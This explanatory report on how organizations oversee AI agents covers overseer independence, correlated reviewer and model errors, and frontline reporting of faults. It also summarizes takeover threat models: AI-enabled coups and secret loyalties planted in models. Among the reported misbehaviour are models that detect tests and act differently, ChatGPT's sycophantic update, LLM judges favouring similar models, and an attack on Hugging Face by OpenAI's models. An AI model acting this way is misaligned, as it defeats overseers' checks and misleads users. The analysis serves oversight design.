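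But local reviewers see only their own part. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a former OpenAI employee who found details of the company's safety procedures "very siloed" and could never tell what it had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. One person's complaint doesn't establish how OpenAI shared information in general, but it illustrates how a laboratory's own employees can be unable to check its safety promises. A central team with a written right to read every log would be much better able to check them, as long as it could get the logs directly from the software without asking the people who appear in them.

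Companies can also control what overseers tell others. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London have become frustrated with legally binding limits on what they can say in public. Some want to be released from their non-disclosure agreements so they can discuss the risks of AI, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risk, and that this discouraged people from trying to publish.

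Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed account of how a model helps with biological weapons could help somebody build one, and information about training methods would be useful to competitors. A company could protect these details and still let overseers disclose that they had found and reported a serious problem, and whether anyone had responded.

### The power to overrule

Facebook provides the best-known example of overseers who found a violation and then met resistance from colleagues with political responsibilities. Its public-policy group dealt with governments and also had a say in how the company applied its content rules. *Facebook's Hate-Speech Rules Collide With Indian Politics* (Purnell and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2020) reported that by March 2020, staff who policed the platform had concluded that posts about Muslims by T. Raja Singh, a politician from India's ruling party,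 broke the hate-speech rules. They had also concluded that he qualified as dangerous, and these findings should have led to a permanent ban.

Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public-policy executive in India, opposed applying the rules to Singh and at least three other Hindu nationalists. Current and former employees told the reporters she had warned that punishing ruling-party politicians would damage the company's business in India. A Facebook spokesperson confirmed that Das had raised concerns about political consequences, but denied that this was the only reason Singh was still on the platform. The company also said it enforced its rules without regard to party. Facebook banned Singh that September, after the article caused an outcry.

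Facebook confirmed that a person responsible for relations with the government had cited political grounds in arguing against enforcement. How much the argument affected the decision can still only be inferred. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, considered it a core problem that one organization was responsible for both the platform's rules and good relations with governments. There is a case for consulting such an organization, since local policy staff know the law and may foresee violence that reviewers elsewhere would miss, but they can give that advice without any power over the decision.

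The Singh case doesn't clearly favour either centralized or distributed oversight. One executive could obstruct a decision about any Indian politician, which is a weakness of centralized authority. But the pressure came from someone close to local politics, and specialists with less to lose in India had judged the posts more strictly. Giving the whole decision to the Indian office might have made things worse.

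In the hypothetical company, the chief executive can overrule the head of oversight in one conversation. Overruling ten reviewers who can each stop their own department's agent takes ten conversations, and any of the reviewers might tell others. Each reviewer is easier to persuade, though, because a junior reviewer knows less about AI than the central team does and may accept a weak argument from someone senior. One simple remedy is to let leaders overrule a stop only in writing, with their name and reason in a record that neither side can edit. This leaves the leaders in charge but prevents them from later presenting the decision as the reviewer's own.

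### Dismissal

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

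The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

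Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people whose work was less inconvenient. To find out, an outsider would need to see the messages, the exact policy, and what happened to other employees who shared similar material. Without that evidence, the claim of retaliation remains an allegation, although the dismissals themselves are documented.

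OpenAI has had comparable disputes before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one, for alleged leaks. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information the company thought the two researchers had leaked. In February 2026 KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation the executive called "absolutely false".

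A company needs to be able to dismiss overseers. Peter Williams held a trusted position when he sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker, and a safety team that nobody could fire would attract thieves. But a rule against sharing secrets, which protects a company from insiders like Williams, also gives it a ready reason to remove an inconvenient researcher.

The effect on those who remain may be larger than the loss of the people dismissed. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Suppose all ten members of a central team see a serious problem, and each has an independent 30% chance of speaking up outside the team. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If the company fires one member and the others become half as likely to speak, the chance falls to 77%. In a department where only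 one reviewer sees the problem, the same fear cuts the chance from 30% to 15%. A team whose members share what they know can therefore withstand some intimidation, though less than these figures suggest, because one frightening dismissal affects everybody and their decisions to speak are not independent.

Dismissing a few specialists can also remove most of an organization's knowledge of a subject, whereas firing one of 200 frontline overseers removes little. But specialists attract more attention. News agencies around the world reported the letter that the three researchers addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, but they probably wouldn't cover a payroll clerk fired for stopping an agent too often.

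Even at a well-known laboratory, one person has little power to change policy alone. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is a former employee's account of trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to agencies in the US Department of Homeland Security, after federal officers had killed at least two people. The campaign grew into an effort to prevent a military AI deal that lacked restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance. The employee wanted the company to keep its ethical commitments under pressure, but had no formal authority over either contract.

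### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to protect oversight by creating formal offices. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the company follows the policy. The officer approves decisions to train or deploy models on the basis of safety assessments, reviews major contracts, checks that the safety work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations, which staff can make anonymously. Reports about the officer can go to the board of directors instead.

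These powers address several means of capture. The officer has a say over resources as well as releases, and it is hard to exclude someone from a decision that requires their approval. When the chief executive and the officer decide that a model is safe enough to deploy under the policy, they must share the decision and the evidence with the board before deploying it.

The office also depends heavily on one person. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the role in 2024. A co-founder can resist pressure that would overwhelm a junior employee, and probably can't be dismissed quietly, but also has a large interest in the company's success and helps to lead the research that the policy restricts. Anthropic can also change the policy, and has revised it since 2025. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves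 them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body.

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They can choose and remove a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. In May 2025, they appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The aim is to give some power over the company to people who don't profit from earlier model releases. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic regards the Trust as an experiment and wanted this provision as a way to correct mistakes in its design. Critics see the provision as a way for investors to remove the Trust's check on the company when it conflicts with their interests.

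The trustees don't monitor any models themselves. They can replace a director who ignores a warning, but only if they learn of the warning. Their financial independence from the company therefore does little good if they rely on its executives for information.

OpenAI's board had even more direct power in November 2023, when it fired chief executive Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Fortune notes that three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI then lost their seats. The dispute was about the board's trust in Altman, not simply safety, but it shows that overseers with full legal authority can lose if the staff and investors they need oppose them.

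### When leaders no longer need other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country. They begin by observing that every would-be dictator so far has needed the cooperation of many people to seize and hold power. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies, and engineers have to keep things running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails.

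AI systems that could do these jobs as well as people would weaken that limit. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, so that an army's AI obeys that person at a critical moment. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. Heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI companies are among those in a position to try this.

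A leader trying to take over would still need the cooperation of some people, including overseers. An overseer who checks a model's training data and behaviour might find a secret loyalty that someone has put into it, and one who reads the logs might see that a chief executive has assigned thousands of agents to plan a takeover. But overseers can provide this check only if the leader can't choose them, restrict what they see, overrule them or fire them. A captured team could be worse than none, because it would reassure governments and the public that somebody was checking.

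Davidson and colleagues want laboratories to set rules against using AI to seize power, and to apply technical safeguards to their own leaders as well as to customers. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties, more openness about what models can do, and giving several institutions access to powerful systems so that none has a monopoly. Their proposals favour several independent overseers over one internal team. One honest overseer with access and a way to raise the alarm might be enough to stop a seizure of power, so the chance that every overseer gives in matters much more than the average number who do.

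The argument is about AI systems that could replace most of a government's or army's staff, and there is no precedent for a coup of this kind. One objection is that taking over a country also requires people to accept the result, and millions of citizens, rival companies and other governments could resist. Another is that controlling physical force would take many robots or weapons, which are slower to build and easier to notice than software. These obstacles make a sudden takeover by a company less likely, but they protect less against a head of state who already commands an army and gradually replaces its people with AI.

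Adding overseers also adds risk, because each person with deep access to a model could steal it or try to plant a secret loyalty in it. An organization could limit that risk by relying on a few groups, each appointed by a different institution and able to inspect the model and its logs but not to change the model alone. A leader would still have to win over several independent groups. The power to stop AI systems needs similar limits, because if governments and companies come to depend on these systems, a single team that can switch them all off would be a target for capture.

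## Why specialists miss the same things

Overseers can be honest, well paid and free from pressure and still all miss the same problem. Suppose the hypothetical company sends its ten reviewers on the same two-day course, which teaches them to look hard at any change to a supplier's bank details. The purchasing agent then starts sending goods to the wrong delivery addresses. All ten reviewers would clear those alerts, so a second check by a colleague would only confirm the mistake. This is a correlated blind spot, a problem that several overseers miss because they share training, tools or assumptions.

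Recruitment can also lead reviewers to miss the same things. A head of oversight who came from security will tend to hire security people, who are good at spotting intruders but may not notice that a payroll agent is applying last year's tax rates. Reviewers see only the actions that their tools flag. If managers judge them by how many alerts they clear in an hour, they will all learn to skip the same slow checks, such as phoning a supplier. Teams also work from lists of known threats, which are useful reminders but omit whatever their compilers didn't think of.

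*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) showed how strongly a task can narrow experts' attention. In the study, 24 radiologists searched CT scans of lungs for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 untrained people who did the same task saw the gorilla either, so expertise wasn't to blame. People in both groups probably missed it because they had been told to look for nodules. The experiment didn't measure how often radiologists miss real diseases that they aren't looking for, but it suggests that a second radiologist with the same instruction is a weak safeguard against such misses.

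OpenAI had a comparable problem with its measurements in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, reports that standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, but it trusted the measurements it had and launched the update. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained.

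### How many opinions a team is worth

Suppose nine equally accurate reviewers each score how risky an agent is, and the company averages their scores. If some reviewers are too high and others too low, their errors largely cancel out. If they tend to be wrong in the same direction about the same agents, averaging helps much less. Let n be the number of reviewers, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's error is no guide to another's, and 1 means that they always err together. Then

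effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine reviewers and ρ = 0.5, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8, so the error in their average score has the same variance as it would with 1.8 independent reviewers. Hiring more people barely helps, because a hundred such reviewers are equivalent to only 1.98 independent ones, and the limit is 1/ρ, which is 2. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the original nine equivalent to 5.

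A company can estimate ρ by slipping faulty actions into the review queue. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 planted actions and each misses 20. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 4 of the same actions. If they both miss 12, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. But people can only plant problems they have thought of, so a team that tests itself won't find a blind spot that all its members share. ρ also doesn't capture a constant error, such as every reviewer rating every agent ten points too safe, because correlation measures only how errors vary together from case to case.

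The formula applies to averages, whereas oversight often depends on whether at least one person notices a problem. The common-cause model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s to study backup equipment, is more suitable. It separates failures that affect one component from failures with a shared cause that disables all the components.

Suppose five reviewers check the same action, and each misses 20% of problems. If they miss problems independently, all five miss about 0.03% of them (0.2^5). Now suppose a tenth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the course they all took. Those shared misses make up 2% of all problems, and all five reviewers miss them.

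| Reviewers who check the same action | All miss the problem, if independent | All miss the problem, if a tenth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

Adding five more reviewers of the same kind would barely reduce the team's failure rate. Improving the course so that the shared cause accounts for only a twentieth of each reviewer's misses would halve it, to about 1%.

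The two models can produce very different estimates for the same team. In the common-cause example, the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is only about 0.08, so the first formula treats the five reviewers as equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. Three independent reviewers would all miss the same problem 0.8% of the time and four would do so 0.16% of the time, but these five do so 2% of the time. A company that knows only the average correlation could therefore badly underestimate how often all its reviewers miss the same problem.

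### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is a software engineering method in which several people or teams separately write programs for the same job, and the computer runs them all and takes a vote. The method is most useful if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reports the best-known experiment on whether the versions fail independently.

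Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program once it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program they had checked very thoroughly.

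Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, far too many to be chance, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together.

Some of the students made the same mistake in their reasoning about geometry. Others made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs, such as points in a straight line. So people can fail on the same cases without copying each other or learning from the same teacher, because some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had described this effect mathematically a year earlier.

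Suppose half of all problems are easy and every reviewer catches them, while each reviewer independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall. Multiplying the overall rates suggests that two reviewers would both miss 4% of problems, but they actually both miss 0.5 × 0.4^2 = 8%, because all their misses are in the hard half. A company that tests its reviewers mostly on easy problems will be too confident in a second check.

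Supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avižienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the experiment's programmers were students, the task was small, and a stricter development process would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that the Los Angeles group had also used students in its experiments. They added that they had tested only whether failures were independent and had never claimed that using several versions was useless. In a companion study, they had found that three programs with a majority vote failed less often on average than a single program, though the improvement was smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

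Better specifications and testing probably remove some shared faults, but nobody can assume that they remove all of them. The experiment is strong evidence against multiplying failure rates as if failures were independent. It is weaker evidence of how correlated human reviewers' failures are, because reviewers can ask questions and learn from one another. That correlation would have to be measured directly.

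### Language models with the same errors

Many specialist teams now use language models to sort alerts or watch other AI systems, so it also matters whether different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a task that matched résumés to jobs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

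*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies how models evaluate each other. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues devised a measure of agreement that adjusts for accuracy. They found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, and that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Models have become much more capable since both studies, so if that trend has continued, the problem is now worse. But multiple-choice questions differ greatly from an agent's actual work, so measurements on real agent logs would be more informative.

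Suppose the company's purchasing agent misreads 100 invoices, and a second model reads each invoice and raises an alert if its answer differs. If the second model's errors are independent and it misreads 5% of invoices, it will misread about five of these 100. But if the two models find the same invoices hard, it might misread 50. By the 60% figure, it would give the agent's own wrong answer on 30 of those and raise no alert. The other 20 would still raise one. Reviewers wouldn't see the 30, so a larger or more skilful team wouldn't help.

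The selection also makes reviewers' own records misleading. Reviewers can measure how many of the alerts they see are false, but not how many harmful actions never became alerts. A company can estimate that number by sending reviewers a random sample of the actions the software didn't flag. In the hypothetical company, a sample of 2 actions an hour would increase the reviewers' load from 50 to 52 and still leave them some spare capacity. But if only one in a thousand unflagged actions is harmful, the sample would include a harmful one about once every 500 hours, so it would be better at finding common mistakes than rare ones.

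Specialists who use models to list threats face a similar difficulty. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. A team that asks five models what could go wrong with an agent may therefore get five similar lists, and the agreement might make the team more confident than it should be.

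### David Robinson on OpenAI

David Robinson's account of OpenAI raises the possibility that a whole industry shares a blind spot. Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports on 12 product launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so he had an unusually broad view of how the company assessed its models.

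Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he still thought the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" its work needs. He wrote that AI companies "don't know how" to achieve it, "but other people do." He wanted AI laboratories to learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake can't lead to disaster.

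That remark is about experience, so it also applies to recruitment. Someone who has worked in a reactor's control room knows routines that a software engineer may never have encountered, and a team of software engineers may not realize it lacks that knowledge. Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. If so, few of his colleagues could remember the company's earlier mistakes first-hand. Still, a count of safety staff from aviation, medicine or nuclear power would be much stronger evidence of a shared gap than one person's impression.

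Robinson also criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He said the failures are growing as systems become more capable. Real use can expose problems that no specialist had listed, which is a good argument for iterative deployment, but the approach depends on the first failure being small enough to recover from. Robinson's example was the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which harmed that company before OpenAI could learn from it.

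He also warned that models are getting better at recognizing when someone is testing them, and may behave differently in actual use. This is an example of a common cause, because if a model recognizes a widely used set of tests, every team that relies on those tests will get the same false reassurance.

In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the journalist Josh Marshall considered how reliable a witness Robinson is. Robinson isn't a programmer or data scientist, and his job was to explain the developers' work to outsiders. He joined in 2023 as a sceptic about catastrophic risk and came to think he couldn't rule it out. Marshall valued this testimony because Robinson didn't come from the circles that usually give such warnings, but suspected that anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs some of its assumptions. An outsider can't easily tell whether Robinson changed his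 mind because of what he saw or because of the people around him. His background makes him a better witness on how the company wrote and reviewed its reports than on whether a particular technical safeguard works.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure they don't become more capable than it can safely manage. That same week, according to Constantin, it shelved the launch of Astra, a model that had failed its safety tests, so the tests can stop a release. The reply addresses Robinson's complaint about care more directly than his remark about experience, although outside testers may bring some experience that the company lacks.

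Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also needs a qualification, because backups at nuclear plants can fail together too. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out all but one of the emergency diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The remaining generator was air-cooled, so it could run without the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Two other air-cooled generators were useless because water had reached their electrical equipment. Their different design had protected them from one shared cause of failure, the loss of the pumps, but not from the flooding.

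### Ten departments with one checklist

Spreading reviewers among departments doesn't necessarily make their errors less alike. If ten departments use the same model to sort alerts and the same checklist to judge them, their reviewers share the same blind spots. Local reviewers may also have more in common than it appears, since they work for the same company, often take the same compulsory training and probably copy each other's templates. Researchers don't appear to have measured whether local AI reviewers' errors are less correlated than a central team's, so the claim that distributing oversight makes it more diverse is plausible but unproven.

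When local reviewers do differ, the benefit depends on the kind of problem. Suppose a faulty update affects the agents in all ten departments, and each department's reviewer independently has a 20% chance of recognizing the fault. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%. If the reviewers think so alike that either all of them recognize it or none do, the chance is only 20%. But departments whose reviewers miss the fault benefit only if a reviewer who recognizes it tells them.

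Differences between departments do not help catch a fault that occurs only in purchasing. The payroll reviewer might have recognized it immediately but never sees purchasing's alerts. A central team can send a puzzling case to a colleague with a different background, if it has one. Diversity therefore helps only when different people examine the same problem or compare their findings.

It also matters how the people differ. Knight and Leveson's programmers came from two universities on opposite sides of the United States, but their programs still shared failures. Giving people different methods seems more promising. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), Basili and Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in programs in three ways: by reading the code, by testing the program against its specification, and by running tests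 meant to exercise every part of the code. Reading found more of the faults in how parts of a program connect, while testing against the specification found more of the faults in the order of its steps. Littlewood and Miller showed mathematically in 1989 that two methods can do better together than they would if their failures were independent, provided that the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other.

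For the purchasing agent, one reviewer could read the agent's log while another phones the supplier without seeing the log or the first reviewer's verdict. An attacker who can fool the first reviewer by hiding instructions in an invoice can't influence what the supplier says. Two reviewers who both read the log would differ much less, even if one had trained as an accountant and the other as an engineer. The phone call takes longer, so the company would have to reserve it for large or unusual payments.

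Mixing people and AI can also reduce shared errors. Steyvers and colleagues, in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022), combined people's and computer models' judgments about what images showed. A person paired with a model could do better than two people or two models, even when one of the pair was somewhat less accurate, because people and models tended to make different errors. This advantage will shrink if the person sees the model's answer first and goes along with it.

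A less skilled person can improve a team if that person's errors are different enough. The five reviewers each miss 20% of problems and together miss 2%, almost entirely because of the gap in their course. If someone from the warehouse replaces one of them, and that person misses 40% of problems but didn't take the course and makes errors independently of the others, the new team misses about 0.8%. The company would probably have found it easier to hire a sixth reviewer with the same training, but that would have left the figure at 2%.

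## What is lost when the frontline stops watching

Frontline staff and users often see an AI system's mistakes before any specialist does. A supplier notices that a payment hasn't arrived, or a payroll clerk notices that someone who left in March is still getting a salary. A central team could have full logs from the AI agents handling these payments and miss both problems, because each payment looks normal in the logs. When an organization makes specialists responsible for oversight, other people may still see these mistakes but stop acting on them.

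Much of what local staff know never appears in central data. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 400 office chairs from an approved supplier at a fair price and within budget. A central reviewer has no reason to object, but everyone in purchasing knows that the office is closing next month. In the Data & Society fieldwork, an error in an agent's analysis of fruit flies came to light because someone knew how that laboratory averaged its data. Organizations can write down more of this knowledge, but people rarely think to record what everyone around them already knows.

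Staff who notice a problem may also assume that the specialists have already seen it. The same diffusion of responsibility makes bystanders slow to help, and the assumption is more reasonable here because watching the agent is the specialists' job. Meanwhile, the specialists may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the agent is working well.

People who do report problems may give up if nobody answers. *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australian hospitals. About 60% of each group agreed that lack of feedback was a barrier to reporting, a higher share than for any other barrier. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many more reports staff would have made if somebody had replied. A central team that receives hundreds of reports will find it hard to reply to them all.

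Skills can fade too, because people who no longer check a task get less practice at it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients before the centres adopted the tool and in 22% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors had lost practice to software rather than to a central team. But the drop came within a few months, so an organization can't assume that staff who stop checking will be ready to start again in an emergency.

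### Twenty faulty actions in 100,000

Suppose the hypothetical company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day. A new fault affects 20 of them, each involving a different customer, and none of the 20 raises an alert. The central team checks a random 1% of all actions. Its chance of seeing at least one faulty action that day is

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

Now suppose that each affected customer has a 5% chance of reporting the problem, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is

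1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

The customers do better at catching the fault, even though 95% of them don't report it, because it happened to all of them, whereas the sample probably missed it.

| How the company looks for the fault | Chance of finding it in one day | Chance in five days |
|---|---|---|
| The team samples 1% of actions | 18% | 63% |
| Each affected customer has a 5% chance of reporting | 64% | 99% |
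| The same, but the team waits for a second report | 26% | 96% |
| Each affected customer has a 1% chance of reporting | 18% | 63% |
| Sampling and a 5% chance of reporting | 71% | over 99% |

If unanswered reports make customers give up, and their chance of reporting falls from 5% to 1%, they become no better than the sample.

Reports also take time to check, and most will be mistaken. If one in a thousand of the unaffected actions leads to a complaint, the company gets about 100 false reports a day and, on average, one real one. Its ten reviewers can make 480 checks in an eight-hour day and already have 400 alerts to clear. That leaves time for 80 reports, so the backlog would grow by about 21 a day. If the team ignored half the reports, the chance of reading a real one on the first day would fall from 64% to 40%. Waiting until two people complain about the same thing would filter out many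 mistakes, but the table shows how much slower it is.

Reviewing a sample of 1,000 actions at thirty seconds each takes more than eight hours, and a reviewer working that quickly could easily miss the fault. If the reviewer recognized it only half the time, the daily chance of catching it would drop below 10%.

The comparison also depends on whom the fault affects. Customers who receive a refund they aren't owed have little reason to complain, and people turned down for a job by a biased hiring tool may never learn why. If all 20 faulty actions concern one customer, the chance of a report could be as low as 5%. A random sample works equally well whether or not anybody knows about the harm, so it catches some problems that users never report.

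### Who discovers break-ins

Computer security has the best records of who discovers a problem. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for its clients. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the organizations in its 2025 cases first found the evidence themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%, often while demanding money. Intruders had typically been inside for 25 days when an outsider told the organization, compared with nine days when the organization found them itself.

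So almost half of these organizations didn't discover their own break-in. That is a good reason to make it easy for outsiders to report problems, but the figures are weak evidence about ordinary staff, because discoveries by a security team and by a receptionist both count as internal. The cases also come from organizations that needed Mandiant's help, so they may leave out companies that caught an intruder within an hour and never called an investigator.

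A 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service shows more clearly how a customer can notice a problem that the provider has missed. Hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that open mailboxes. They got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, criticized Microsoft for failing to detect the theft and relying on a customer to notice something wrong.

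That customer was the State Department. Its security operations centre saw odd activity on June 15, and the next day a rule the centre had written to detect unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. They soon noticed that the owners of the affected accounts were helping to prepare the secretary of state's trip to Beijing, a connection that Microsoft's engineers would have had much more trouble seeing.

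Local knowledge wasn't enough, though. The rule used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence, and few if any of the other victims had one. The Cyber Safety Review Board said that the licence alone wouldn't have been enough either, because few organizations studied the log in detail and smaller ones would have struggled to. The State Department's team, by contrast, had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. The Commerce Department, which lacked the licence, learned of its break-in from Microsoft a week after the State Department's discovery and couldn't get the earlier logs it needed to investigate.

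The State Department was on the frontline as a Microsoft customer, but its security team was made up of specialists. The case therefore supports having skilled overseers in several places more than relying on ordinary users. The FBI found that some victims didn't know the hackers had read their email, even after Microsoft had tried to notify them. Central oversight was also essential once the State Department had raised the alarm, because only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

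The discovery of the XZ backdoor in 2024 depended much more on one person. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent over two years gaining the trust of its maintainer and then hidden code in it that could give an attacker control of other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who develops the PostgreSQL database, was measuring its speed when he noticed that remote logins to his test machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He remembered an odd error message from weeks earlier, traced both the error and the slow logins to XZ Utils, and published a warning on March 29.

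Freund wrote that he wasn't a security researcher, so a security team might not have counted him among its overseers. The malicious versions had so far reached mainly test releases of Linux, and he probably prevented a very serious attack. But other people had installed the same versions without noticing anything. Freund had unusual technical skill and a reason to care about a half-second delay, and he could read the program's source code, which few customers of an AI company can do with its models. An organization can't count on such luck, but it can make sure that someone like Freund knows where to send a warning and gets an answer.

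### Complaints about ChatGPT and Claude

AI companies have also learned about faults from users, sometimes after their own tests had missed them. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to good test results and a small trial with users. According to OpenAI, these experts talk to each new model to get a feel for how it behaves. None of the testers explicitly named flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

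OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, a launch it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Users helped cause this problem as well as reveal it. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. People in the trial liked the result. A thumbs-up shows only that somebody enjoyed an answer, but in a written complaint a user can explain that the chatbot praised a terrible plan. An organization that counts ratings but doesn't read complaints may miss the more useful feedback.

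OpenAI has since said it will block launches because of testers' impressions even when the measurements look good. This seems right for faults the company has no test for. But testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a good model, and without a record of how often that happens, it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserves.

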